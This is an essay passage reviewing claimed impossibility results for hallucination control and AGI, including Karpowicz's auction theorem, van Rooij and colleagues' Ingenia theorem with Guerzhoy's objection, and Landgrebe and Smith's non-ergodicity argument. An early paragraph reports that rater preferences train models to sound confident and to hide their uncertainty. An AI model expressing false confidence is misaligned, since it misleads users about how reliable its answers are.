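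Human ratings can create the same incentive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so models learn to produce these even when they are unsure. It also reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), however, cites evidence that larger models are reasonably good at judging their own certainty on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Both findings could be true, since a model may have useful internal signals of uncertainty that it has been trained not to express.

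An earlier theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala sets a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models, which are roughly those that produce different kinds of statement as often as they occur in the text being imitated. As Karpowicz (2025) summarises it in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, the minimum is the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. The theorem is much more informative than the diagonal argument because it gives a rate and a reason. But the minimum no longer applies if developers train a model to decline questions about rare facts, because the model is then no longer calibrated in this sense.

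### A conditional impossibility

Karpowicz's own theorems are weaker than the paper's title suggests. He pictures the parts of a language model as bidders in an auction, each of which has some knowledge and competes to influence the answer. Under certain conditions, he proves, no way of combining the bids can have all of these properties:

- Each part reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The answer expresses no more confidence than the parts supplied.
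- Every relevant part has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

The auction version relies on an economics theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont about combining private information. It applies only when the parts compete over a fact they all hold. Karpowicz has two further versions, one for parts that report probabilities and one for a simplified transformer, each with its own assumptions. He writes that together they are not "a proof that every model or every query must fail". He also compares the results with Gödel's theorem, but only as speculation, and does not use the comparison in the proofs.

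He uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, so an answer can be a hallucination and still be true. In the transformer version, the amount of excess also depends on how we choose to divide the model into parts. Anyone applying the theorem to a real model would have to show that this measure of excess confidence corresponds to something users care about.

In Karpowicz's example, a user asks how a negotiation between two countries ended, and the model's only relevant information is that they were discussing a trade agreement. The model could report this and add that it has no information about the outcome. He accepts that this answer is truthful and uses the information the model has, but says users may find it irritating and unsatisfying. Many users would accept this answer, and would be much more irritated to learn that the model had made up a treaty.

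### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys". They argue that nobody could find the right program in a reasonable time, but they don't deny that cognition could be a form of computation.

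They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A learning method receives examples of situations and of how people behaved in them. It has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, such that for a new situation

chance of a suitable behaviour ≥ (number of suitable behaviours / number of possible behaviours) + a small margin.

The first term on the right is the result of choosing behaviours at random. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but not too quickly, and the method may fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore require very little. Their result, the "Ingenia Theorem", is that even this is intractable, which is a stronger claim than if they had required more.

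The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of examples, each of which consists of a string of bits and a label, 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which. On standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for every source. But a fast method for AI-by-Learning could:

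1. Give the method examples from the source, as if they were situations and behaviours.
2. Test the program it finds on new examples.
3. If the program clearly beats a coin toss, some short program predicts the labels perfectly. If the method keeps failing to find such a program, none does.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The first step is the weak point. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, points out that the examples in AI-by-Learning are supposed to come from human behaviour, but the examples in the reduction can come from any source. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might be useless on arbitrary bit strings, in which case it wouldn't help with Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction.

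The proof works if AI-by-Learning means learning from every possible source of examples. But then it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The bridge premise is that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of these functions, and van Rooij and colleagues do not prove it.

Guerzhoy gives reasons to doubt it. Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess, for example, nearly always make legal moves, and photographs look nothing like random dots. A learner whose inductive bias suits this structure could succeed where one without it would fail. He also applies the "proves too much" test. The mathematics of the proof stays the same if we replace "AGI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet" (a well-known collection of photographs), so the proof would also apply to a task that neural networks learned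 to do in 2012.

The low bar that van Rooij and colleagues set creates a similar problem, because language models trained on human writing already predict the next word far better than chance. This is strong evidence that human writing is not the worst case, though it doesn't refute a theorem about the worst case. Children also learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples. Anyone who explains this by the brain's inborn structure accepts that the right structure makes the problem feasible, and would need another argument to show that engineers cannot supply that structure.

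Guerzhoy considers a defender's possible reply that human behaviour does include the hard cases, because people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper. He says it is far from obvious that people can execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads, and if they write down their steps, the learner can learn from those too. He agrees that no learner could predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key. But no human observer could either, so an AI doesn't need that ability to be human-like.

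Van Rooij described the theorem more cautiously in a talk. According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language studies, she presented a proof that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The abstract of the published paper omits this qualification, which matters because engineers always make such assumptions when they choose a kind of network and a training method.

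The journal that published the theorem later published Guerzhoy's objection, in 2026. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts skeptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke and uses the theorem to illustrate how precise definitions can expose a flaw in a proof. Guerzhoy's department hosts that paper, so its assessment may not be independent. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that AGI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

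### Landgrebe and Smith on non-ergodic systems

Landgrebe and Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is mathematically impossible, and defended the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They reason that computers can only carry out mathematical models, and that nobody can construct an adequate model of the human mind or of the world it deals with, because both are "complex systems", which keep changing and depend on their history and surroundings.

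The argument's main formal claim is that such systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run is the same as the average over all possible runs. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls it a thousand times gets about the same average as a thousand people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original wealth, a loss of about 5% a round.

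After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, but one with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for most of the average.

The usual guarantees for a trained machine learning model assume that it will be used on cases from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life is non-ergodic, so new cases will always include something from outside that distribution. Good results in training and testing therefore, in their view, provide "no guarantee as to future performance". They conclude that the models needed for AGI "are not and will not become achievable".

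The gamble is non-ergodic, yet we have just modelled it in a few lines. Its rule never changes, so a statistician could infer it from one player's record and use it to predict everyone else's odds. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simple and say that real complex systems are different because they lack regular patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns, not on non-ergodicity. Human behaviour has plenty of patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have learned mostly correct syntax from them.

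The more serious problem is the fifth misreading, which takes "no guarantee" to mean "not achievable". People have no guarantee either. Doctors who trained before 2020 had never seen a case of COVID-19 during their training, and statistical learning theory did not guarantee that their experience would help, but much of it did. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what intelligence is. They also hold that the brain is entirely physical. So at least one physical system copes without the guarantee, and the lack of one cannot by itself show that a machine would fail.

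### Does AGI need a perfect model?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the book's argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". It may mean that nobody knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. They cite the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility, but offer no comparable proof of their own claim. They appeal to the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out a revolution in mathematics.

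Rapaport also denies that AGI would need a perfect model of the brain. A self-driving car only has to be at least as safe as human drivers, who have accidents. People act on incomplete models of the world, and he thinks they could not act at all if they had to consider everything. Information about every atom of gas, for example, would only distract the pilot of a hot-air balloon. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

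The book's answer is that the errors of an approximate model of a complex system grow exponentially. That is why nobody can forecast the weather for a particular day next year. But an intelligent system can keep observing and correct its mistakes. A driver can drive all day without predicting the next hour's traffic, because she watches the road and adjusts the steering as she goes.

Rapaport does not show that AGI is possible, and he doubts that statistical learning alone would achieve it. His criticism leaves Landgrebe and Smith with only the claim that current methods are inadequate, which may be true but is a forecast about engineering.

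### The argument from physics

Some critics think physics refutes Landgrebe and Smith. They argue that the brain is a physical system and that a powerful enough computer could simulate any finite physical system, so a computer could do whatever a brain does. The second premise is known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, after a 1985 proposal by the physicist David Deutsch.

Landgrebe and Smith point out in reply that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. They say that a simulation would need the state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, along with the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could measure all of that. They also say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a model that could predict an open environment.

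The first two replies are reasonable and show that the argument from physics does not give engineers a practical way to build AGI. But Landgrebe and Smith object that people cannot obtain the model of a complex system, and add that they do not claim the system's behaviour is "uncomputable once known". Their objection is closer to the weaker of Rapaport's two meanings than to a mathematical impossibility, and it does not rule out building an intelligent machine without copying a brain.

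The third reply fails because an exact simulation of one person's brain would have human-level intelligence. It would not need to predict its environment better than that person can.

Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument about another theorem, which some supporters of AGI cite for more than it proves. In 1989 mathematicians proved that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. Supporters infer that a network could represent intelligent behaviour. But the theorem does not establish whether training would find the right network, or how much data and computing power that would take.

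Landgrebe and Smith also argue that test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. For example, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Some models could also reproduce solutions from memory. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that a broken test does not show that a model lacks the ability, and that models have kept improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

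Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on continually renewed tests because they cannot cope with text sequences absent from their training data. Unlike a theorem, this prediction could turn out to be false. The manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 would count against it if the proofs are correct and new, since no model could have memorised them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics has explicit rules and is therefore what they call a "logic system", not a complex system. A better test would then be work without explicit rules, such as negotiating a contract or running a small business for a year.
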